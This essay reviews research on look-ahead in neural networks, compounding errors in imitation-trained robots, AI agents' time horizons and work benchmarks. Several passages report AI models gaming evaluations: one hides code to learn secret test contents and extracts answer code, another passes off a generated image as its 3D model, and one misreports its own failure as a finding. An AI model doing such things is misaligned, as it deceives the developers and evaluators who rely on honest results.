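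"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" also identifies a single connection that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero lowered the odds the network gave to the correct first move by enough to turn a 50% probability into 18% or less. A probe trained on the network's activations could identify the best third move with 92% accuracy.

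These figures come from 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected from 900,000. They excluded any that a weaker network could solve or that Leela failed. They don't claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position, and their results were weaker when Black's reply didn't land on the square White had just moved to.

Representing one good line of play also doesn't amount to searching. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

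### How far heuristics can go

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to approximate a strong chess engine. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the resulting model reached grandmaster strength without search. Chess has far too many positions for any network to reach that level by memorisation.

This is good evidence that a system can perform very well without a separate search program, but much weaker evidence that heuristics are enough. The engine that supplied the training answers did search, so the transformer learned from the results of a great deal of planning. Also, "without search" means only that the software around the network doesn't search. Leela's network plays without search in the same sense, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside it.

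Explicit search also remained useful on hard problems. A larger network that Guez and colleagues trained solved 80% of the hardest Sokoban levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94% of them, but took ten hours.

Arithmetic is a clearer case of heuristics at work. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single procedure like the one children learn. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns and raise the scores of matching answers. One, for example, boosts "5", "05" and "005". Such rules could combine to give the right answer. Suppose that, for 41 + 37, one neuron boosts answers between 70 and 80 and another boosts answers ending in 8. Only 78 is boosted by both, even though neither neuron computes the sum.

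A network can answer many different questions correctly without a general method. Addition is fairly easy to do with heuristics, because a few overlapping patterns identify the answer. In Sokoban, moving one wall can change the whole solution, so it is harder to see how a fixed set of patterns would work.

A network may also contain both look-ahead and learned priors, which are roughly general expectations about which moves are good. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles that Leela's network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. The study concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

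### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If larger networks became better optimisers with slightly wrong goals, their remaining errors should become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose two archers always miss by a metre. One always misses to the right, so her incoherence is 0. The other misses left and right equally often, so his is 1.

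The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer answers to the same question were also more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the result.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. These models all date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

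Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate an optimiser that moved downhill in steps of fixed length on a bowl-shaped surface, much as Flint's square-root program does on a curve. The transformers learned to predict each step from the current position, then made whole descents using their own predictions. Larger transformers ended closer to the bottom, but as size increased, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency (variance).

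This test is useful, but it may underestimate what training can achieve. During training, the transformer started every step from the optimiser's position, so it was never trained to recover from its own mistakes. It was scored on how closely it copied each step, not on whether it finished near the bottom. Training that rewarded the outcome would select more strongly for the ability to recover.

Incoherence is also a proportion of total error, so it can rise while performance improves. If bias² falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and variance from 0.5 to 0.15, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but total error falls from 1 to 0.2. By Flint's definition, the system with the lower error is the better optimiser, because it ends up closer to its target. The results therefore count against the idea that capable models fail mainly by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, but not against Shah's claim that useful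 systems will be robust optimisers.

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so it is hard to produce one by training. This is true of exact optimisers, but approximate ones, such as passively stable systems, are much more common and usually survive small changes.

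They also point out that variance usually builds up unless something corrects it, for example by averaging several answers. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging 16 independent answers reduces incoherence from 50% to about 6%. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited because they chose tasks with clear correct answers, where the training objective was unlikely to differ much from the intended one. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias would then dominate.

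### From small networks to language models

The Sokoban network is much smaller than a large language model, with about 1.3 million weights rather than billions. Its activity is also laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan and what it would look like. Language models have no such layout, and studies of planning in them have relied on narrow tests in which a later word constrains an earlier choice.

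Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used rhyming couplets to study whether language models plan ahead, because a writer who wants the second line to rhyme may choose its last word before starting the line. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and the signal grew stronger with model size.

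Probes alone would have suggested that every model family planned its rhymes ahead, but replacing the activity at the line break changed the rhyme only in the Gemma-3 model with 27 billion weights. In that model, information about the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. All the other models kept referring back to the first line's rhyme word as they wrote.

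*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined how models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. The researchers found features in Qwen-3 models that represent that word. Strengthening these features greatly improved performance where "an" was correct, but had almost no effect where "a" was correct. Mid-sized models had far fewer of these features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right, and the smallest models seldom had any.

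Here too, the plan had a limited effect. Strengthening the features often made a model write the planned word, but seldom made it choose the matching article. Planning a word or a rhyme is also much simpler than planning a project, so these results suggest that some ingredients of planning appear as models get larger, but not that large models search for ways to reach goals.

Experiments on small networks are most useful for showing that training can produce a planner. Training on reward alone produced one in Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different architecture and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they add that nobody knows whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

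Failing to find search in a network is much weaker evidence than finding it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism for choosing between plans in the Sokoban network. A year later they found one, though they still could not label 21 of the network's 96 channels. A similar failure in a network thousands of times larger would be very weak evidence that it doesn't search.

Current AI agents can also plan in the reasoning they write out, which a study of a single forward pass would miss. Researchers can read this reasoning, but they still have to check whether changing the plan changes what the agent does, as Bush and colleagues did with the routes in Sokoban.

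## How errors build up and get corrected in robots and AI agents

A robot that learns by imitation can measure its surroundings at every step and still fail to correct its mistakes. In the usual method, behavioural cloning, people demonstrate a task and a network learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. Demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so the data contain few examples of recovery. A small error can therefore put the robot in a situation unlike any in its data. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and may take it even further from what was demonstrated.

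*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives limits on the loss this can cause. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε. If ε is measured only in situations the expert reaches, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². If ε is measured in the situations the learner itself reaches, the excess is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

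With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, these limits are 10 and 0.1. To see where the square comes from, suppose the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it has a 9.5% chance of making a mistake, and a mistake spoils about half the steps on average, so it gets about 4.9 steps wrong per attempt. Over 1,000 steps, the average is 368. A learner that recovers after one wrong step averages 0.1 wrong steps over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000.

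But u isn't always small. If a robot drops a glass and it breaks, even an expert can't undo the damage, and u may be as large as T. The second limit is then no better than the first, so training in recovery helps only with mistakes that can be corrected.

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger that provides this practice. The learner attempts the task, the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the next version trains on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but it takes a lot of the expert's time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes a method that takes less of it, adding random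 noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations. The expert then has to recover from small errors, and these recoveries become part of the training data. In theory, this makes the repeated rounds unnecessary.

A robust optimiser needs sensors, but it also has to respond correctly when something has gone wrong. A learned policy may do so only in situations close to those it trained on.

### Robots that look less often

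Most robots trained by imitation now use action chunking. From a single observation, the network predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before it looks again. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), nearly every large effort to train robot policies since the method appeared has used it. In a range of settings, it works better than choosing a new action at every step, even though Shah's example of the car without sensors suggests that robots should do worse when they look less often.

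One explanation is that chunking leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. A 100-step task split into chunks of ten needs ten decisions. If each decision still goes wrong with probability 0.001, the limit falls from 10 wrong steps to 0.1 wrong decisions, or one wrong step if each decision affects ten steps.

Lazzati and colleagues tested whether action chunking helps because it makes fewer decisions. They used a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step, as an ordinary policy does, but bases it on an old observation. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policy succeeded at least as often as action chunking. Making fewer decisions therefore can't be chunking's main advantage on those tasks.

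The old observation itself seems to help. In the demonstrations, the robot's camera images from ten steps earlier were the best predictor of a person's current action, perhaps because people take time to react. An old observation also can't show the robot's latest error, so the robot is less likely to respond badly to that error.

In other settings, a delay alone didn't explain the whole benefit. A network that predicts 20 actions from each observation learns to predict any given action from observations of 20 different ages. Lazzati and colleagues argue that it therefore behaves like a group of 20 slightly different policies, which is more robust than any one of them. When they chose the delay at random instead of running chunks, performance matched that of action chunking in every simulated and real setting they tried.

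If a task is passively stable, chunking could also help by limiting harmful feedback. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* develops this explanation mathematically. Suppose that a = 0.5 in the feedback equation from earlier, so that errors halve by themselves at each step, and that the learner has wrongly learned to push by 0.6x, in the same direction as the error. If it acts at every step, it multiplies the error by 1.1 each time. If it makes this push once and then waits for four steps, the error shrinks to 7% of its original size before it acts again.

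In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) checked how often that condition holds in twelve manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to an action and measured whether its effect grew or shrank, first while the policy carried out the rest of its chunk and then while it replanned from the new situation. The error clearly shrank in few states. Among states with a clear result, growth was common, and replanning seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage.

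This error correction is surprisingly weak for systems that use feedback, but a robot can amplify a small error and still finish the job. Its hand may take a different path to the cup, and Flint's definition requires only that the cup ends up in the right place. Goyal's results therefore show that these policies don't reliably return to their original path, which is a stricter test than reaching the target.

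Chunking isn't direct set-up either, because the robot looks again after each chunk. In the earlier equation, one measurement every 25 steps was enough when errors persisted without growing. Action chunking is evidence that useful robots can work with infrequent feedback and that learned feedback can do harm, but not that robots can work without any feedback.

### A half-life for AI agents

AI agents built on language models write code, run programs and use websites, often over hundreds of steps. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that will ruin the job unless it is repaired. An agent that repairs no errors will finish 37% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it will finish 90% of the time, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. If it repairs 99 in 100, it will finish 99% of the time.

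METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve passes 50%. It is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the agent runs.

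Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these curves. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so if h is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.322 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). Ord thought the model's good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

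The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. But METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that were generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the formula predicts about three times shorter.

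The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was about 289 minutes, meaning it could finish half of the tasks that take people that long. The formula therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, so the agent failed one in five tasks of that length.

### Falling failure rates or mixed tasks

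One possible explanation is that agents fail mostly near the start. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that allows the failure rate to change during a task:

0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. The human figure fits an oddity that Ord noticed in 2025. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them 6% of the 12-hour tasks. They completed over 20%, and k = 0.37 gives 22%.

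Ord accepted the new analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, where he put k at about 0.6 for most agents. A lower k makes an agent better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon but worse on shorter ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the two models imply these horizons:

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
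|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

Even k = 0.6 gives an 80% horizon well above the measured 27 minutes, and matching that measurement would take a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, but its estimated k was close to that of other agents. This puzzled him, and he suspected noise because there is little data on any single model.

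The 99% row is especially uncertain. METR's curve has a different shape from Hamilton's and fits the data about as well, but it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The data don't show which curve is right, and much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, even if the failure rate didn't change during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 147 minutes and its 80% horizon is 22 minutes. The ratio is 0.15, almost exactly what k = 0.6 gives. The 80% horizon is so short because the agent often fails hard tasks even when they are short.

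Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precise the data. But running the same tasks repeatedly can help. If the failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs are as risky as one two-hour run. If it falls, the two short runs are as risky as one run of more than two hours, because both go through the risky opening. If it rises, they are as risky as one run of less than two hours. In Hamilton's formula, the equivalent single run is 2^(1/k) times as long as each short run, which is four times for k = 0.5 and 1.4 times for k = 2.

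Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. In the older data, runs from separate batches suggested a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. The newer data were less clear. Runs from separate batches suggested a rising rate for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way. When Zhao used every pair of runs, but only the tasks for which METR had timed people, the results suggested a rising rate for none of the ten strongest models.

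These results depend on assumptions the data can't verify, such as the assumption that hard long tasks were not more likely to be rerun. Zhao wrote the preprint alone and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, so the work needs independent checking. Even if the results hold, they could arise either because errors compound as an agent works or because tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

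Simpler figures that Zhao cites also suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. When an agent attempted a METR task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases. Another analysis estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. That length was only about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. So whether an agent is able to do a task usually decides the outcome, and random slips explain less of its failure than the 1,000-step example might suggest.

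Zhao recommends separating these explanations by testing agents on the opening parts of a task as well as the whole, and by inserting errors to see whether the agents recover. Goyal's robot experiments do something similar over much shorter periods.

Agents have become far more capable since Ord proposed his model, but nobody can tell from METR's time horizons alone how much of the improvement comes from recovering better from errors and how much from making fewer. METR (2026) introduced a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on it was initially 320 minutes, but a later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. It also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion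 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

### Long chains of easy steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured errors more directly by giving language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that the models only had to carry out easy steps. If any error is fatal and errors are independent, small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693, and at 99.99%, about 6,900.

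But models made more mistakes when the text they were working from already contained some of their own, so the errors were not independent. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It resembles the imitating robot's problem because each error changes the model's next input.

Errors can build up quickly when each one makes later errors more likely. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of error per step, and each error raises that chance by one percentage point. After 100 steps it will have made 1.7 errors on average, compared with 1 if past errors had no effect. After 300 steps it will have made about 19, compared with 3.

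Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were less prone to it and could carry out many more steps in one go. Nothing outside the models corrected their answers, so the improvement came from the models themselves and the extra computation they used. The leading agents in 2026 also reason before answering, so forecasts based on the error rates of older models that answered immediately would be too pessimistic.

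Software around a model can correct errors as well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. MAKER combines three methods:

- It divides the puzzle into single moves and gives each to a separate agent, so no agent has to read a long history of earlier mistakes.
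- It asks for several answers to each move and uses voting to choose one.
- It throws out answers that show signs of trouble, which reduces the risk that several votes share the same mistake.

Voting greatly reduces mistakes when errors are independent. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a single agent has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If agents vote on each move and the first option to get three votes wins, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 100 million, even if all the wrong answers agree. The chance of getting all million moves right rises to 99%. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, most moves needed only the first few votes, so correcting the remaining errors added little to the cost.

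In this case, nearly all of the robustness came from the software, but it also depended heavily on the puzzle. Every move has a clear correct answer, the state of the disks is fully known, and only the player moves them. All the noise is in the agents' answers, so the system can remove it by comparing answers, without checking for unexpected changes in the world. A program of a few lines could also write out the whole solution in advance. The experiment shows that a long process can be reliable even when the model it uses is not, but the puzzle is one of the rare tasks for which direct set-up works perfectly.

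### Running a shop

Businesses also face noise, such as unpredictable customers and late deliveries. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests how well language-model agents run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The agents could do the individual tasks, which are very simple, but their performance often got worse over time, so the difficulty lay in staying coherent over the whole period. These were early-2025 models, and the agents of 2026 can handle far longer tasks.

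*AutoVend* (2026), a newer test, suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared. One agent manages 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. Demand differs between sites, which include factories, offices and homes, and refilling a machine costs money and takes time. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a rule-based system for controlling stock.

A typical stock rule orders more whenever the supply falls below a set level. It measures and corrects without comparing plans, so it is much more like the thermostat than like a general AI. If demand rises for any reason, the machine empties sooner and the rule triggers an order sooner. This supports Shah's claim that useful work needs correction, but it also shows that a general reasoner isn't always the best way to provide it. The comparison favours the rule because people had already worked out which quantity to watch and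 how to respond. If a supplier closed down or a site banned one of the products, someone would have to intervene.

*AutoVend* doesn't show that language models are bad at business in general. A company could give an agent the stock rule as a tool and let it deal with the exceptions. The combined system might be more robust than either part, because the software would handle routine variation and the model would handle new problems.

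### Checks that reveal mistakes

An agent can only repair an error if something reveals it. Errors are unusually easy to detect in software work, because a failed test often shows where the program went wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared transcripts from GPT-4 and a later model, and found that newer agents were much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed. But agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback, or when they had to look for relevant information without being told to. An agent's ability to recover therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the information the task provides.

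Checks can also change what an agent aims for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR said its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

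The model was very good at getting past obstacles if one counts only whether it passed, but the developer wanted working software rather than a passing score. When the check is flawed, better error correction makes this problem worse, because an agent that fails to pass legitimately may keep trying until it finds a way to cheat.

METR has since added tasks whose results have no simple check. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people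 at scoring philosophical arguments. In both tasks, an agent gets little sign of whether it is on track until an expert looks at the result.

Data from real work support the same conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecast. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because they need tasks that a computer can score. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison may not be entirely fair because staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve.

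## How much paid work needs a robust optimiser, and who supplies it

Real work is messier than a benchmark, but messy work doesn't always need a robust optimiser. A translator may struggle with a badly written contract, yet the contract doesn't change while she works on it. A stockroom is much simpler, but it empties if nobody keeps ordering. So Shah's claim that *most* useful tasks need a robust optimiser depends less on how hard tasks are than on four other properties:

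- The result may be a finished object, such as a report, or a state that someone has to maintain, such as a full warehouse.
- Errors may die out, persist or grow if nobody corrects them.
- Checking the result may be cheap or expensive.
- The disturbances may be familiar enough for a prepared rule to handle, or they may be new.

In the feedback equation, the length of the job and the factor a determine whether a plan carried out without measuring stays within tolerance. Work on an object ends, so errors have limited time to build up, but a state can drift for as long as someone wants to maintain it. The effort of checking determines how often it is worth measuring. A simple rule can respond to the measurements when the disturbances are familiar, but someone has to work out what to do about new ones.

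| Task | Result | Errors left alone | Checking | Disturbances | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld on a production line | Object | Don't affect the next part | Cheap | Familiar | Fixed motions |
| Translated document | Object | Persist | Expensive | Mostly familiar | A draft and a review |
| Repaired computer program | Object | Persist | Often cheap | Often new | Repeated attempts and tests |
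| Roof kept clear of rain | State | Die out | Cheap | Familiar | A slope |
| Warehouse kept in stock | State | Persist | Cheap | Mostly familiar | A stock rule |
| Company turned around | State | Often grow | Slow and expensive | New | People who keep revising the plan |

In a failing company, feedback is both necessary and difficult. Losses drive away suppliers and good staff, which causes more losses. A new strategy may take a year to show results, and no earlier case matches exactly. The warehouse also needs a robust optimiser in Flint's sense, but a very simple one is enough on most days.

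The same kind of work, such as translation, can also fall into either category. A company that wants a brochure translated is buying an object, but one that wants its website available in French while the English pages change every day is paying someone to maintain a state.

### Factories that remove the noise

Many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements. This works because engineers arrange for every part to arrive in nearly the same place. A frame called a jig holds the part still, and a fence keeps people out of the robot's way.

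Suppose a weld has to land within 1 mm of a seam, and the robot's movements typically vary by 0.1 mm. If the parts are typically 5 mm out of position, about 16% of the welds will land close enough. If a jig reduces that error to 0.3 mm, 99.8% will. The robot runs the same program in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from its surroundings.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint similarly wrote that people can tip the world into a basin of attraction and then let go. A jig with tapered guides creates a small basin, because it pushes a slightly misplaced part into position without measuring anything.

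But jigs wear out, and if this one shifts by 0.001 mm with every part, half of the welds will miss after 1,000 parts. If a technician measures and resets it every 200 parts, no more than about 0.6% will miss at any point. The robot still welds in open loop, but the technician closes the loop for the production line as a whole by taking one measurement for every 200 welds. People also redesign the jig when the product changes and repair the line when it breaks in a way nobody planned for.

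Whether most tasks need a robust optimiser therefore depends on how finely one divides the work. If each weld is a task, a factory completes thousands of tasks a day by direct set-up, but if running the factory is a single task, it needs a robust optimiser, and people make up a large part of that optimiser. Shah's tasks include their environment, so welding with a jig and welding without one count as different tasks. His premise is much more likely to hold in environments as people find them than in those engineers have rearranged.

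Rearranging the world to simplify a task is only worthwhile when the task comes up many times. A jig that costs $20,000 and saves $2 per part pays for itself after 10,000 parts. A garage that repairs a different fault in every car can't recover that kind of cost, so its mechanics have to examine each car.

### Work with a complete brief

The office equivalent of a jig is a complete brief with every necessary file attached. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested how well AI models do work of this kind. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task asks for a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts then compare unlabelled deliverables from a model and a professional.

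On a subset of 220 GDPval tasks, Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra model.

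These results show that much valuable work can consist of one worker making something from written instructions. They don't measure what share of all work is like this, because Patwardhan and colleagues selected for it. The researchers chose occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, and left out work that involves communicating with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also supplied the full context of each task, although workers often have to find out what a client or manager wants. A model did worse when they gave it less context.

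Feedback helped even when the brief was complete. GPT-5 often made obvious formatting mistakes, so Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and check them before finishing. They also improved the software around it. The share of runs in which the model inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The new instructions also raised its win rate by five percentage points.

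The noise in those slides came from the model, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, and not from the outside world. Shah argued for feedback because the world is noisy, but an unreliable worker needs feedback even when the world stays still. If models become reliable enough to get such files right the first time, they will no longer need feedback for this reason. Restocking the warehouse will still require feedback, because its stock will keep running down.

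### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed for clients, rather than on tasks that experts had written for a test. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Half of those with recorded times took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

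The best agent in the original tests succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The newer agents also had better software and up to 24 hours per project, so only part of the rise is due to better models.

The gap between the two benchmarks, 74% against 4% in February 2026, doesn't show that real work is too noisy for direct set-up, because the freelance projects also came with complete briefs and agents were instructed not to ask questions. The projects differ mainly in that they take longer and mostly require images, sound, video or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. In the 2025 tests, evaluators judged 46% of the deliverables to be of poor quality, 36% to be incomplete and 18% to have corrupted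 or unusable files. These failures show that the agents lacked skills, but not whether the work needs a robust optimiser.

But some of the missing skill was the ability to correct mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that couldn't check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant operating a game or inspecting a building design. The Center for AI Safety later improved the results by adding a second agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the second agent accepts it or the budget runs out.

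Such a critic is useful only if it judges work accurately. When the centre built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, about two-thirds of the projects it accepted were not good enough. An agent that kept revising until this judge approved would often stop too early. In one project, GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of from its crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which current agents do badly.

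Agents fail more often on METR's software tasks as the tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, success doesn't fall as the time a person needs goes up. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours. For these projects, the kind of work seems to matter more than the number of chances to make a mistake.

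The jobs that Mazeika and colleagues excluded are more relevant to Shah's premise than the scores are. They left out open-ended roles, teamwork, contact with clients, work on a client's live services, and work that can't be judged on the spot, such as improving a website's position in search results. They dropped 18 of Upwork's 64 categories. About half of these, including project management, customer service, recruiting and digital marketing, appear to fall under those exclusions. (They dropped others for unrelated reasons. AI could already do much of the content writing, for example.) In the excluded jobs, a worker typically has to keep something going while other people react, so an agent could score 100% without doing the kind of work for which Shah's premise is most plausible.

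*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test somewhat closer to an ongoing job. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the models had to gather context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The staff would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a colleague had submitted it.

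The models did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It had the measurement it needed but misread it, so more feedback would not have helped without better judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round in which none of the six models tested met the organisation's standard for employees.

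### Who corrects the errors

If a model writes drafts and a person corrects them, the two together may reliably produce good work even though the model alone doesn't. Shah's premise is only that something must make the whole system robust, so the claim that the AI must do it needs separate evidence.

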